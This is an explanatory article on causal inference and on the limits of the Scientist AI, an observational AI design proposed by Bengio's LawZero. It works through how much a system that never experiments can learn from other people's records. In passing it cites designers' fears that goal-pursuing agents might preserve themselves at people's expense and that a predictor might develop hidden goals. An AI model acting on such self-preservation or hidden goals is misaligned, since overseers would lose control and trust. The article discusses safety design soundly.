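# What purely observational AI scientists lose by forgoing active experimentation

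## What is a purely observational AI scientist?

A purely observational AI scientist is an AI system that works out how the world operates from data others supply, and never acts on the world to get more. The best-known design is the Scientist AI, which Bengio, Cohen and colleagues proposed in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) as a safer alternative to AI systems that pursue goals. Yoshua Bengio, the paper's lead author and a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, has since founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to build it.

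Human scientists usually experiment as well as observe. They heat things, knock out genes in mice and give half of their patients a placebo, because observation alone often doesn't show what causes what. How much an AI system loses by never experimenting depends on the question and on whether it can still learn from other people's experiments.

### Seeing and doing

Observing a variable means recording the value it happens to take, while intervening on it means setting that value from outside. For example, recording which of your neighbours carry a cigarette lighter is observation, but giving all of them a lighter is an intervention.

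The two can produce very different numbers. In an invented town of 10,000 adults, 2,000 smoke. Nine in ten smokers carry a lighter, as does one in ten non-smokers. Lung cancer develops in 10% of the smokers and 1% of the non-smokers, whether or not they carry a lighter. Of the 2,600 people who carry lighters, 188 (7.2%) get cancer, compared with 92 (1.2%) of the 7,400 who don't. Anyone who saw only the lighters and the diagnoses would find cancer nearly six times as common among people with lighters.

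Now let the town council hand a lighter to everybody. Nobody starts or stops smoking because of it, so 280 people out of 10,000 get cancer, or 2.8%, exactly as many as before. If the council confiscates every lighter instead, the figure is again 2.8%. (The smokers buy matches.)

A notation from the computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes the two. P(cancer | lighter) is the probability of cancer given that we see a person carrying a lighter, here 7.2%. P(cancer | do(lighter)) is the probability of cancer if somebody makes the person carry one, here 2.8%. The expression do(X = x) means that someone sets the variable X to the value x from outside, as the council does when it hands out the lighters.

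The two figures differ because of smoking, which in this town is a confounder, meaning a common cause of two variables that makes them correlate even if neither affects the other. Hot weather, for example, makes ice-cream sales and sunburn correlate because it increases both.

A causal graph is a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. The graph for the town has one arrow from smoking to lighters, another from smoking to cancer, and none between lighters and cancer. Intervening on lighters erases the arrow into "lighters", because the council now decides who has a lighter, regardless of who smokes. The arrow from smoking to cancer stays. Having a lighter is then no longer correlated with smoking, so it is no longer correlated with cancer either.

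We can sometimes answer a "doing" question from observations alone. If the town's register also lists who smokes, and we assume the graph above is right, we can calculate the 2.8% as 10% of a fifth of the town plus 1% of the other four fifths. The effect of the lighters is then identifiable, meaning that the data and assumptions together determine it uniquely. If the register omits smoking, the effect is not identifiable, because we would see the same 7.2% and 1.2% in a different town where fumes from lighter fuel cause the extra cancers and smoking plays no part. Ten million more such entries would make both percentages more precise, but we still wouldn't know which town we were in.

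In Bayesian statistics, which treats learning as updating probabilities, a posterior is the set of probabilities that a reasoner assigns to hypotheses after taking the data into account. Someone who thinks a lost key is equally likely to be in a coat or in the car, and then finds half of the coat's pockets empty, should now assign a probability of two in three to the key being in the car. The odds between two hypotheses are multiplied by the ratio of the data's probabilities under each one. Those pockets were certain to be empty if the key was in the car and had an even chance of being empty if it was in the coat, so the odds of car to coat go from 1:1 to 2:1.

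So when two hypotheses give every possible observation the same probability, the ratio is always one and the odds never change. A reasoner with the short register is in this position. If it starts out undecided between "smoking did it" and "lighter fuel did it", it stays undecided forever. If the council asks what would happen to the cancer rate after a ban on lighters, its best answer, given what it knows, is the average of 2.8% and 1.2%, which is 2.0% and wrong in both towns. A real reasoner would probably do better, because it would know something about lighter fuel from other sources, including experiments that somebody ran.

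### Four kinds of access to experiments

So it matters a good deal how close a system gets to experiments, its own or anyone else's. Suppose the question is whether a drug prevents strokes.

An observation-only system gets hospital records, in which patients or their doctors decided whether to use the drug, and sicker patients may well have taken it more often. If the system also gets published clinical trials, in which researchers assigned the drug at random, it becomes a record-trained learner. It did not choose which trials were run, but its data include their interventions.

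An experiment adviser drafts the trial that it expects to be most informative, and people decide whether to approve it and carry it out. A system that runs its own experiments doesn't need people for these steps. For example, it picks a compound, has a robot apply it to cells in a dish, reads the result and picks the next compound. In learning theory, an active learner is any system that chooses its next query or experiment based on earlier results. An adviser can also count as one if people run the experiments it proposes and show it the results, though it has to wait for them to do so.

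Strictly speaking, "purely observational" describes only the system with nothing but the hospital records. People often use the phrase for the record-trained learner too, since it runs no experiments of its own either, and much of the disagreement about such systems comes from confusing the two. A critic thinking of something like the lighters objects that no amount of passively collected data will separate cause from correlation. A defender answers that the system will have read every drug trial ever published. Both may well be right, because they are describing different systems.

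Any language model trained on a large share of the scientific literature is a record-trained learner. The literature describes many interventions, but the model learns only from other people's written accounts of them, and only of the experiments that somebody had a reason and the money to run.

### What the Scientist AI is

In a proposal published in February 2025, Bengio and his co-authors describe a system that explains the world from observations, in contrast to systems that take actions to imitate or please people. It has two parts: a world model that generates theories to account for the data, and an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions. Given a question and a context, the inference machine would return the probability that a statement is true or that an event will happen.

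The names of the parts have changed since. *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview from LawZero by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, describes a "generator" that proposes hypotheses and an "estimator" that judges how probable they are. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), the technical paper that makes the formal case for the design, has a "Predictor". That is the clearest name for the component that returns probabilities, which its designers intend to have no goals.

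The motive is a fear of AI agents, systems that act in their environment to achieve goals. Bengio and colleagues argue that nobody yet knows how to set an agent's goals safely, and that a very capable agent might come to preserve itself at people's expense. They think a system built only to understand would deliver many of the benefits of AI without that danger. Older proposals for "oracles", AI systems that only answer questions, are similar. Fornasiere and colleagues build on one of these, by Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke (2017), when they work out how to train a predictor whose forecasts may themselves change what happens.

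Under the classification above, the Scientist AI is a record-trained learner rather than a purely observational one in the strict sense. Its designers use "observations" to mean anything in the data, and they intend the data to cover much of what humanity has written down, including trials and laboratory reports. They do not want it to take text at face value, so they plan to rewrite the training data to give the source of every claim, a step that Fornasiere and colleagues call contextualization. A published trial would then appear as the fact that a certain team reported fewer strokes among patients who took a drug, and the Predictor would have to infer whether the drug prevents strokes. This should help against bad trials, but it also means that the Predictor receives even experimental results as testimony and has to estimate how reliable they are.

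Under the proposal, people would still run experiments, including those the system suggests. Bengio and colleagues hold that a good predictor can help design experiments, because its probabilities can be used to judge which tests are worth running. They conclude that science does not need AI agents trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) to make discoveries. They also acknowledge that more computing power should bring the system's answers closer to the correct posterior for the data it has, but that only more data, or more informative data, would reduce the uncertainty remaining in that posterior. Without such data, they write, some aspects of the world may "remain invisible".

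LawZero's overview is stricter in tone. If two theories fit all past observations equally well, the Scientist AI "rests in that ambiguity and averages across both possibilities", and it has no drive to find out which is right. In the town with the short register, it would answer 2.0% and investigate no further. This is compatible with a system that designs experiments if the drive to find out comes from people. A researcher who is unhappy with the 2.0% can ask what each theory predicts for a ban on lighters in a single street, see that the predictions differ, and try the ban. How well this arrangement works in practice is a separate and important question.

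Bengio and colleagues list three uses for the system: as a tool for human scientists, as a guardrail for AI agents, and as an aid to research on building smarter AI safely. A guardrail blocks an action or an answer when its predicted probability of harm is too high. It faces the problem of causes even though it has no discoveries to make. Fornasiere and colleagues give "Will taking this action cause harm to humans?" as an example question, and this is a question about do(action). Records of what happened when other agents chose similar actions in other circumstances can mislead a guardrail, just as the lighters misled the reader of the register.

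### Where the project stands

LawZero (2025) announced its founding in Montréal on 3 June 2025, with a technical team of just over 15 researchers. It grew out of Mila, the Québec AI institute that Bengio also founded. Donations funded it at first, and The Logic, a Canadian news outlet, put the initial sum at a reported US$30 million.

In September 2026 the governments of Canada and Germany jointly promised LawZero a much larger sum. The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026) reports it as CAN$300 million (US$216 million), while LawZero (2026) describes it as "up to" that amount. According to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026), the money will pay for a larger research team, an office in Berlin and dedicated computing infrastructure in Canada.

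The Scientist AI does not yet exist as a complete working system. Fornasiere and colleagues describe the work as under way, with tests of each component at increasing scale. The first working products, starting with the guardrail, are due to be demonstrated in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a Canadian magazine piece from November 2026. Claims about what the Scientist AI can or cannot find out are therefore about a design, and the evidence for them has to come from theory and from systems that resemble it in some respects.

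The design may also change. When LawZero released its formal safety case in July 2026, it presented the result as an argument that rests on assumptions and concerns a single risk, that the Predictor itself develops hidden goals. The argument does not by itself cover more capable agents built on top of the Predictor. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (LawZero, 2026) adds that LawZero's current research is heading toward such agentic extensions.

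## Which causal questions can data without interventions answer?

### Three explanations for one survey

Suppose a health survey of everyone in a large city records whether each person regularly eats a food additive (X) and whether they have an illness (Y). Out of every 100 people, 45 eat the additive and are ill, 45 avoid it and are well, 5 eat it and are well, and 5 avoid it and are ill. In symbols, P(1,1) = P(0,0) = 0.45 and P(1,0) = P(0,1) = 0.05. So 90% of the people who eat the additive are ill, compared with 10% of those who don't. The city wants to know whether to ban the additive.

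At least three stories fit these numbers exactly. In the harm model, half of the population happens to eat the additive, and it makes most of them ill. In the craving model, half of the population falls ill for some unrelated reason, and the illness makes people crave foods that contain the additive. In the gene model, neither affects the other, but half of the population carries a gene that gives people a taste for such foods and also makes them prone to the illness. (To get the numbers right, let all of the carriers and nobody else eat the additive, and let 90% of carriers and 10% of other people fall ill.)

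| | Ill, among people who eat the additive | Ill, if everyone had to eat it | Ill, if nobody could eat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm model | 90% | 90% | 10% |
| Craving model | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| Gene model | 90% | 50% | 50% |

The survey measures only the first column. The city needs the other two, which differ between the models. The harm model gives P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 0.9, and the others give 0.5.

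A bigger survey doesn't help, for the same reason that more entries in the lighter register didn't. Any given record is equally probable under all three models. If the city starts by giving each model a probability of one third, survey data will never change those probabilities, and its estimate of P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) will stay at about 63%, which is wrong under all three models.

If researchers ran an experiment in which they fed the additive to ten people picked at random and nine fell ill, the probability of the harm model would rise from a third to about 95%. The experiment would not help separate the craving model from the gene model, since any given result is as likely under one as under the other. To separate those two, researchers would have to give people the illness and watch what they eat.

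### More variables help, up to a point

Researchers can sometimes work out the direction of an arrow from observational data if they measure a third variable. Suppose they also test everyone's blood for a chemical, C, and assume for now that there are no hidden common causes. If the additive raises the level of the chemical and the chemical causes the illness (a chain, X → C → Y), then the additive and the illness correlate in the city as a whole, but not among people with the same level of the chemical. The same happens if the chain runs backwards, or if the chemical causes both the illness and the taste for the additive (a fork, X ← C → Y).

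In a collider, by contrast, two variables both affect a third (X → C ← Y). If the additive and the illness both raise the chemical, they are unrelated in the city as a whole but correlated among people with the same level of the chemical. Someone who has a high level and never eats the additive is probably ill, because something else must have raised the level.

Independence tests can pick out the collider, but they can't separate the fork from the two chains. Those three graphs form a Markov equivalence class, a set of causal graphs that imply the same conditional independences. Thomas Verma and Judea Pearl showed that two graphs belong to the same class exactly when they have arrows between the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders, counting only those whose two causes have no arrow between them. Gillispie and Perlman (2013), in *Enumerating Markov Equivalence Classes of Acyclic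 Digraph Models*, used this rule to count the classes by computer.

Three variables allow 25 causal graphs without loops, which fall into 11 classes whose members independence tests cannot tell apart. Only four graphs are alone in their class: the three possible colliders and the graph with no arrows. The six graphs that connect every pair of variables form a single class, so if every pair stays correlated whatever else we condition on, independence tests reveal no directions. With ten variables, a class contains fewer than four graphs on average, but it can contain as many as 3,628,800, and a graph picked at random has only about a 7% chance of being alone in its class.

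Even these figures are optimistic, because they leave out hidden common causes and so exclude the gene model from the start. Inferring a graph from the data also requires that every independence comes from a missing arrow, a condition called faithfulness. An additive that caused an illness by one route and prevented it equally often by another would violate this condition.

Graphs in the same class can give quite different answers about an intervention. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) compares two chains. In the forward chain, a middle variable copies X and Y copies the middle variable, with occasional random errors. In the backward chain, the copying runs from Y to X. If each copying step has a one in ten chance of error, the two chains produce identical data. Yet setting X to 1 makes Y equal 1 with probability 0.82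 in the forward chain and 0.5 in the backward one.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

Ties like these are the normal case. Above seeing and doing, Pearl puts a third layer of questions, imagining, which covers what would have happened otherwise, such as whether a patient who ate the additive and fell ill would have stayed well without it. A complete description of the mechanisms, with a rule that computes each variable from its direct causes and from chance, determines the answers at all three layers. But the causal hierarchy theorem, which Bareinboim and colleagues prove, shows that for almost any set of mechanisms, complete knowledge of one layer is not enough to answer some questions in the layer above it.

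"Almost" here means that if someone drew a set of mechanisms at random from any smooth distribution over the possibilities, the probability of drawing an exception would be zero. One exception is when Y simply equals X, with no chance involved, so the answers about seeing and doing also settle the questions about imagining. All the exceptions are of this kind, between doing and imagining. Seeing alone never settles every question about doing, because for every set of mechanisms, some other set produces the same observations but gives a different answer about at least one intervention. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) shows that this also holds with infinitely many variables.

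The proof builds the rival set of mechanisms. If any of the variables depend on each other, the rival has a single hidden cause that drives all of them, much as in the gene model. If none of them do, the rival contains an effect that never shows in the data. In one example from Bareinboim and colleagues, half of the treated patients recover and so do half of the untreated, so the treatment looks useless. In the rival version, three quarters would recover if everybody got the treatment, because a quarter of the population would be cured by it but never receive it. So finding no correlation doesn't prove that there is no effect either.

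These limits apply however clever the learner is. Bareinboim and colleagues point out that more computing time, memory or data from the same layer makes no difference. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) makes the same point about machine learning methods, however elaborate. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that the gap exists in the other direction too. If we knew only what happens when people have to eat the additive, we couldn't work out who eats it by choice.

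Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) give a lower bound on the resulting error in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*. Suppose two models fit every possible observation but predict different results for 40% of the interventions we care about. A learner that only observes can't tell which model is true, and wherever the models differ, its answer can be right under only one of them. It will therefore be wrong about at least 20% of all the interventions we care about under at least one of the models.

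The usual way of testing a machine learning system doesn't catch this. Khanzadeh and colleagues trained image classifiers on 60,000 pictures, each with three digits, in which ink hue was correlated with digit size. The classifiers made no errors on new pictures of the same kind. When the researchers edited single digits, the classifiers gave the wrong answer for the digit's shape 26% of the time, as often as a rule based only on hue.

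The theorem is about what follows from observations alone, with no causal assumptions. It doesn't rule out learning causes from observation, and Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading it that way. It also doesn't determine how far apart the possible answers are or imply that every effect is in doubt. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright's slogan for this is "no causes in, no causes out", and most work on causal inference is about how little one has to assume.

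### What different assumptions buy

Data without interventions can bound the illness rate under an intervention with almost no assumptions. Half of the city already eats the additive, and 45 of every 100 inhabitants both eat it and are ill. If the other half had to eat it too, anywhere from none to all of them could fall ill. So P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)), the illness rate if everyone had to eat the additive, lies between 45% and 95%, provided that being made to eat it has the same effect as choosing to. The same reasoning puts the illness rate after a ban between 5% and 55%.

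By subtraction, the additive changes the illness rate by between −10 and +90 percentage points. Ibeling and Icard use the inequalities behind these bounds in their proofs. For a yes-or-no cause and outcome, the range is always 100 points wide and always includes zero, so we can never tell from it whether the additive is harmful. If we assume the additive doesn't prevent the illness in anyone, the range shrinks to between 0 and 90 points, though a city deciding on a ban would want a narrower one.

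Using **timing** requires only the weak assumption that causes come before their effects. If people had been eating the additive for years before they fell ill, we can rule out the craving model, but not the gene model or any other hidden common cause. A city that initially thought all three models equally likely would now consider harm and gene equally likely and estimate P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) at 70%. Dates can also mislead, because an illness that changes people's appetite years before diagnosis will look like a result of their diet.

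**Measured confounders** let researchers compare like with like. Bareinboim and colleagues invent a disease for which the crude figures are badly wrong. Of the patients who took a certain drug, 74% survived, compared with 32% of those who didn't. But doctors mostly gave the drug to patients with high blood pressure, which in this disease is a sign of natural resistance. Splitting the patients by blood pressure gives a different picture:

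| Patients | Share of all patients | Survival with the drug | Survival without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| High blood pressure | 23.75% | 100% | 70% |
| Normal blood pressure | 76.25% | 1.6% | 30.7% |
| Everyone, as recorded | 100% | 74% | 32% |
| Everyone, after adjustment | 100% | 25% | 40% |

The last row weights each group by its share of all patients, as we did with the smokers in the lighter town. Giving the drug to everybody would cut survival from 40% to 25%. This calculation is called back-door adjustment, and its general formula is P(y | do(x)) = Σz P(y | x, z) P(z), where z runs over the values of the measured confounders Z. It works if X doesn't affect Z and Z blocks every back-door path between X and Y. A back-door path is one that starts with an arrow into X.

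Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, set out further conditions for answering causal questions without interventions. There must be no unmeasured confounders. In their example of a job-training programme, motivated people may be more likely both to enrol and to find work anyway, and motivation is hard to measure. The treatment must also be well defined, and obesity, for instance, is not a well-defined treatment. Finally, one person's treatment must not affect another's outcome, as a neighbour's vaccination does.

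To make this adjustment, researchers also need people of each kind in both groups. They wouldn't have them in the gene model. Even if the city tested everyone's DNA, it would find no carriers who avoid the additive, so there would be nobody to compare the other carriers with.

**Natural experiments** come from outside events that change what people do for reasons unrelated to their health. Suppose a factory strike takes the additive off many shelves in one district, and the share of people eating it there falls from 50% to 30%. In the harm model, the illness rate eventually falls from 50% to 34%, while in the other two models it doesn't change. Dividing the 16-point fall in illness by the 20-point fall in consumption gives 0.8, which is the true effect in the harm model (90% minus 10%).

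A variable that shifts the cause in this way, here the strike, is called an instrument. It must affect the illness only through the additive, and it must not share a cause with the illness. If the strike also made sugar scarce, we would wrongly attribute sugar's effects to the additive. The result also describes only the people who changed their diet because of the strike, unless we assume that the additive affects everyone equally. Still, a strike can be useful without being planned as an experiment, and a system with a very large archive could search for thousands of such events.

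**Front-door adjustment** can estimate a causal effect despite an unmeasured common cause, if researchers have measured the mechanism. Suppose the additive can cause the illness only by raising the level of the chemical C, and a hidden gene affects people's diet and their risk of illness but not the chemical. The correlation between additive and chemical is then entirely causal. Researchers can estimate the chemical's effect on the illness by comparing people who eat the same diet but have different levels of the chemical, because holding diet fixed blocks the route through the gene. Combining the two steps gives P(y | do(x)) = Σc P(c | x) Σx′ P(y | c, x′) P(x′). The method requires that the additive have no other route to the illness, and that no hidden factor influence both the chemical and either the additive or the illness.

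Pearl's do-calculus, a set of three rules for rewriting expressions that contain do(), covers both kinds of adjustment and many stranger cases. As Bareinboim and colleagues explain, it is complete, which means that if an effect is identifiable (determined by the causal graph and the available data), some sequence of the rules will derive it. A machine could do all of this without intervening, provided that someone or something supplies the graph.

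**The shape of the noise** can sometimes reveal part of the causal graph. For example, people's dose of the additive might be spread evenly between 0 and 10 units, and the severity of their illness might equal the dose plus a random error spread evenly between −1 and 1. Severity then varies over a range of 2 at any given dose, but the range of doses depends on severity. Among people with a severity of 5, the dose varies from 4 to 6, while among people with a severity of 10.8 it varies only from 9.8 to 10. If severity caused the dose, something would have to make the error shrink at both ends of the severity range.

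With bell-shaped (Gaussian) doses and errors this clue disappears, because the data look the same whichever variable is the cause. Ibeling and Icard cite the general result that observational data determine the model completely if all relationships are linear, the noise is not Gaussian and there are no hidden common causes. Those are strong conditions, and the method also needs fine-grained measurements. The yes-or-no survey of the additive is symmetrical, so it contains no such clue.

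Dhir, Power and van der Wilk (2023), in *Bivariate Causal Discovery using Bayesian Model Selection*, use the prior to infer the direction of an arrow. Their method can separate graphs in the same Markov equivalence class, and it beat earlier methods on a wide range of benchmark datasets. In the additive example, the posterior stayed at the prior because the three models had fixed parameters and all gave the same probability to any given dataset. This need not happen to a reasoner who is unsure of the parameters but has views about which mechanisms are plausible, because the same data may be more probable under one direction of the arrow. The inference then depends on those views, which may be wrong.

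**Differences between places or periods** can also help. Suppose that in a second city, 80% of people eat the additive. If the harm model is true and only eating habits differ, 90% of those who eat it will still be ill. If the craving model is true and more people eat the additive because more of them have the illness, 98% will be. So a researcher who finds 90% again has reason to drop the craving model, assuming the cities differ in only one mechanism. This result again can't rule out the gene model, since a city with more carriers would also show 90%.

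### Experiments that are already on record

The learner could decide between the harm and gene explanations if it could read a report of a randomized trial of the additive. The causal hierarchy theorem allows this. Bareinboim and colleagues conclude from it that answering a question at one layer requires knowledge from that layer or a higher one, and a trial report provides knowledge about interventions. A learner trained on records is in much the same position as the person who carried out a reported intervention, except that it must judge whether the report is reliable.

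An observational system can also combine experiments to answer a question that none of them tested. Suppose one laboratory fed the additive to volunteers and measured the chemical in their blood, another gave patients the chemical and followed their health, and no one tested whether the additive itself causes illness. If the additive affects illness only through the chemical, the two trials together give the answer: P(y | do(x)) = Σc P(c | do(x)) P(y | do(c)). The do-calculus is complete for such combinations too, so in principle, given a graph, a system could search the literature for every unasked question that existing experiments already settle.

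Applying a result to a new setting requires further assumptions. Suppose a trial found that the additive makes 20% of young people and 60% of old people ill. If 80% of the participants were young, 28% of them fell ill overall. In a town where only 30% of people are young, reweighting the two age groups gives 48%. This works if the trial and the town differ only in age, or in other things that don't change the effect. If they also differ in something that does change it and that the trial never recorded, such as people's gut bacteria, reweighting can't correct for it. Predicting the effect of a new dose or a related compound is harder still, because the prediction depends on a theory of how the additive works.

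Training a model on experimental data also doesn't guarantee that it will use the data properly. In *Evidence-Type Competition*, Xun (2026) trained small language models on simulated worlds where a hidden confounder makes two variables correlate negatively even though one has a positive effect on the other. Raising the share of interventional data in training from 0% to 100% did not make the models better at identifying the sign of the effect.

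Accuracy depended on the evidence in the prompt. Shown only observational records, a model trained entirely on interventional samples got the sign right in 7 of 50 worlds and reversed it in 29. Models shown a mixture of observations and relevant interventions got 18 right, and models shown only relevant interventions got 41. In the mixed case, deleting the observations from the prompt was enough to produce the correct answers, so the models already had the ability to find the sign, but the correlations were suppressing it.

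These models were tiny, with about 26 million parameters, and their worlds were artificial. A version with 0.93 billion parameters still reversed the sign more often when it was given the mixture, though it was also worse overall when given interventions alone. A much larger model may not have the same weakness. But a learner trained on the scientific literature does get a mixture, because the literature contains far more correlations than trials, often about the same variables. A system like the Scientist AI would have to learn to give a trial more weight than many surveys that contradict it.

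### Is a predictor stuck with correlations?

One objection to the Scientist AI goes further than the theorem. The critic argues that its designers want a system that models causes, but they build it out of conditional probabilities, which only describe associations. On this view, the system will learn only associations however much data it gets, and it can't find the right causal model without causal assumptions or actions of its own.

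The part about conditional probabilities is wrong, or at least it depends on what one conditions on. "The probability that this person is ill, given that they eat the additive" is an association. "The probability that this person is ill, given that a researcher made them eat it" is also a conditional probability, and it answers the question about doing. *Replacing the do-calculus with Bayes rule* (2019) gives a recipe for calculating it with ordinary Bayesian methods:

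1. Draw the causal graph for the people in the data, with a parameter for each mechanism.
2. Draw a second copy for the situation after the intervention, and remove the arrows into the variable that someone is setting.
3. Let both copies share the parameters of every mechanism except the one that the intervention replaces.

After that, interventions need no special notation. A companion paper, *Causal inference with Bayes rule* (2019), concludes that this approach gives the same answers as the do-calculus, as long as one model covers the world before and after the intervention. In the harm model, the 90% risk from eating the additive is a shared parameter, so it carries over from the survey to the experiment. In the gene model, the shared parameter is the risk that comes with the gene, and the answer is 50%.

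The Scientist AI's training target is compatible with this. Bengio's talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* describes the target as the Bayesian posterior probability of a statement, given a context and the whole dataset. It says the system can express unobserved causes in ordinary language and answer questions about them, so the target doesn't confine the system to correlations between things it has seen. But Bengio assumes a fairly flat prior, which has a drawback that most discussions of priors can ignore. The prior's influence usually becomes negligible with enough data, but in a case like the additive it persists however much data the system has.

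The critic is still right that a system needs causal assumptions or actions. One could reply that such assumptions are easy to find. Causes generally precede their effects, and people are usually right when they write that one thing causes another, so a system that learns to use causal words as people do will learn a lot about what causes what. But the critic can answer that timing alone settles few causal questions, and that a system that learns causes from human writing is a useful index of what people already know but hardly a scientist.

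The rejoinder is fair about timing, which ruled out one of the three models and did not distinguish between the other two. But it undersells the writing. An index can only return what somebody put into it, while a system that combined the trial of the additive with the trial of the chemical would infer an effect that nobody had measured or written down. So would a system that noticed the strike and compared illness rates between districts. Such inferences are certainly science, though whether they are right often enough to rely on is an empirical question.

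The critic has a stronger case when the record contains no evidence to combine. Suppose nobody has tested the additive or anything like it, no strike has interrupted the supply, and nobody knows what it does in the body. Then even a system that has read everything ever written will put the risk at 70%, when the true figure is either 90% or 50%. Feeding the additive to ten volunteers would probably show which.

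## How much is an experiment worth, and can more thinking replace it?

An experiment on ten volunteers would probably show whether the additive causes the illness, while ten more survey records would show nothing new. Two common measures of that difference are how much we can expect to learn and how much we can expect our decisions to improve.

### Information in bits

The statistician Dennis Lindley proposed the first measure in 1956, for experiments meant to gain knowledge rather than to make a decision. It uses entropy, Claude Shannon's measure of uncertainty. If M is the unknown true model and P(m) is the probability we give to model m, the entropy in bits is H(M) = −Σm P(m) log2 P(m). Two equally likely models have an entropy of one bit, and the city's three equally likely models (harm, craving and gene) have an entropy of log2 3, or 1.585 bits.

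The expected information gain of an experiment is the average drop in entropy that it brings. We go through the possible outcomes, work out the posterior and its entropy for each, average those entropies according to how probable the outcomes are, and subtract the average from the entropy we started with:

EIG(e) = H(M) − Σo P(o | e) H(M | o, e)

Here e is the experiment and o is an outcome. *Optimal experimental design* (2024) explains that the expected gain is never negative, and that it is zero exactly when the outcome is independent of what we want to know. One more record from the city's survey has an expected gain of zero because all three models give the same probability to any given record.

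Suppose researchers feed the additive to one volunteer, which is a single trial of do(X = 1). The volunteer falls ill with probability 90% under the harm model and 50% under the other two, so the probability of illness before the trial is 63%. If the volunteer falls ill, the probability of the harm model rises from 33% to 47%, and the entropy drops by only 0.061 bits. If the volunteer stays well, the probability of the harm model falls to 9%, and the entropy drops by 0.236 bits. The average drop, weighted by the probability of each outcome, is 0.125 bits.

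That is not much, and an equivalent definition in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (2023) helps explain why. The expected gain is also the amount by which learning the true model would, on average, reduce our uncertainty about the outcome. Before the trial, we have 0.948 bits of uncertainty about whether the volunteer will fall ill. If we knew the true model, 0.823 bits would remain on average, because all three models leave a good deal to chance. Only the other 0.125 bits come from not knowing which model is right.

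Ten volunteers bring about 0.69 bits, which is less than ten times 0.125 because later results partly repeat what earlier ones showed. However many people take part, the gain can't exceed 0.918 bits. That is the whole uncertainty about whether the harm model is true, and do(X = 1) can't separate the craving model from the gene model. The remaining 0.667 bits are a two-thirds chance of ending up with a toss-up between those two. To get them, researchers would have to run do(Y = 1). In the craving model 90% of the people given the illness would eat the additive, compared with 50% in the gene model. (No ethics committee would allow this, of course.)

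All these figures assume that the true model is on the list. *Optimal experimental design* mentions this condition for choosing between models in general. Suppose ten volunteers eat the additive and none falls ill. Each of the three models gives this result a probability below one in a thousand, so the sensible conclusion would be that all three are missing something. Experiments sometimes reveal things that nobody had thought to assign a probability to, and the formula doesn't count this benefit.

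### Information that changes no decision

The engineer Ronald Howard developed the second measure, the value of information, in the 1960s. *Information Systems in Management Science* defines it as the value of the outcome with the information minus its value without it. For a decision maker who picks the best action a, judged by a utility U, this becomes:

VoI(e) = Σo P(o | e) maxa E[U | a, o] − maxa E[U | a]

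The first term is what we can expect if we choose after seeing the result, and the second is what we can expect if we choose now.

Suppose the city considers a ban on the additive, which would eliminate jobs and raise food prices, about as bad as 20 extra cases of illness per 100 people. A ban would prevent 40 cases per 100 people if the harm model is true, and none if either of the other two models is true. With equal priors on the three models, a ban would prevent 13.3 cases per 100 on average, which is less than 20, so the city shouldn't impose one yet. If the city could learn for certain whether the harm model is true, it would have a one in three chance of finding that a ban has a net benefit equivalent to preventing 20 cases per 100. That information is therefore worth 6.7 cases per 100 people.

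| What the city does before deciding | Expected information gain (bits) | Value of information (cases per 100 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Collects any number of survey records | 0 | 0 |
| Feeds the additive to one volunteer | 0.125 | 0 |
| Feeds it to ten volunteers | 0.69 | 5.5 |
| Feeds it to a great many volunteers | 0.918 | 6.7 |
| Also gives many people the illness | 1.585 | 6.7 |

The last experiment adds 0.667 bits but has no value for this decision, because the city should leave the additive alone whether the craving model or the gene model is true. The result would matter to someone else, such as a doctor who wants to know why patients eat badly.

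A ban is worthwhile only if the harm model is more than 50% likely. Testing one volunteer would move that probability to either 47% or 9%, so the city would not impose a ban in either case. But if two volunteers are tested and both fall ill, the probability rises to 62%, which would justify a ban. Testing the pair is worth 2.1 cases per 100. Two experiments can therefore be valuable together even when each is worthless alone, and anyone who judged each experiment only by its effect on the next decision would never run the first one.

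Scientists often can't calculate the value of information, because their findings may bear on decisions that nobody has thought of yet. *Information Systems in Management Science* calls the definition straightforward but says that applying it to real situations is extremely difficult, if not impossible. Information gain is easier to use because it requires only a list of hypotheses and what each one predicts, but somebody still has to choose which uncertainty matters. In an example from *Optimal experimental design*, a substance spreads from an unknown source and drifts across a square, and researchers have one sensor. The best place to put it for finding the source is quite different from the best place for predicting the concentration at a particular spot later on.

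### How many experiments settle a whole graph?

Choosing among three models of two variables is a small problem. Scientists often want the causal graph of a system with hundreds of variables, and observation alone can leave a huge number of candidates. Gillispie and Perlman found an average of fewer than four graphs per Markov equivalence class, but most of the graphs they counted were dense, meaning that many pairs of variables have an arrow between them. Jahn, Eberhardt and Schulman (2025) proved in *Lower Bounds on the Size of Markov Equivalence Classes* that the expected size of a class grows almost exponentially with the number of variables if each variable has only a few arrows on average. For random graphs that allow hidden common causes or feedback loops, it grows exponentially or faster.

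For example, suppose there are twenty separate pairs of variables, with one arrow in each pair and no other arrows. Observation shows that the members of each pair are connected but not which one is the cause, so there are 2^20 candidates, or just over a million. Researchers can find the right one with a single experiment, in which they randomise one variable from each pair (set its value by lottery) and see whether its partner responds.

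Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2005), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, worked out how far this trick goes. An experiment in their sense randomises any set of the variables, or none, on as many subjects as it takes to get exact answers. For any two variables A and B, there are three possibilities:

- If the experiment randomises A but not B, a correlation that persists whatever else we condition on means that there is an arrow from A to B. Otherwise the arrow runs from B to A, or there isn't one.
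- If it randomises neither, it shows whether there is an arrow, but in the worst case it doesn't show the direction.
- If it randomises both, it shows nothing about the pair.

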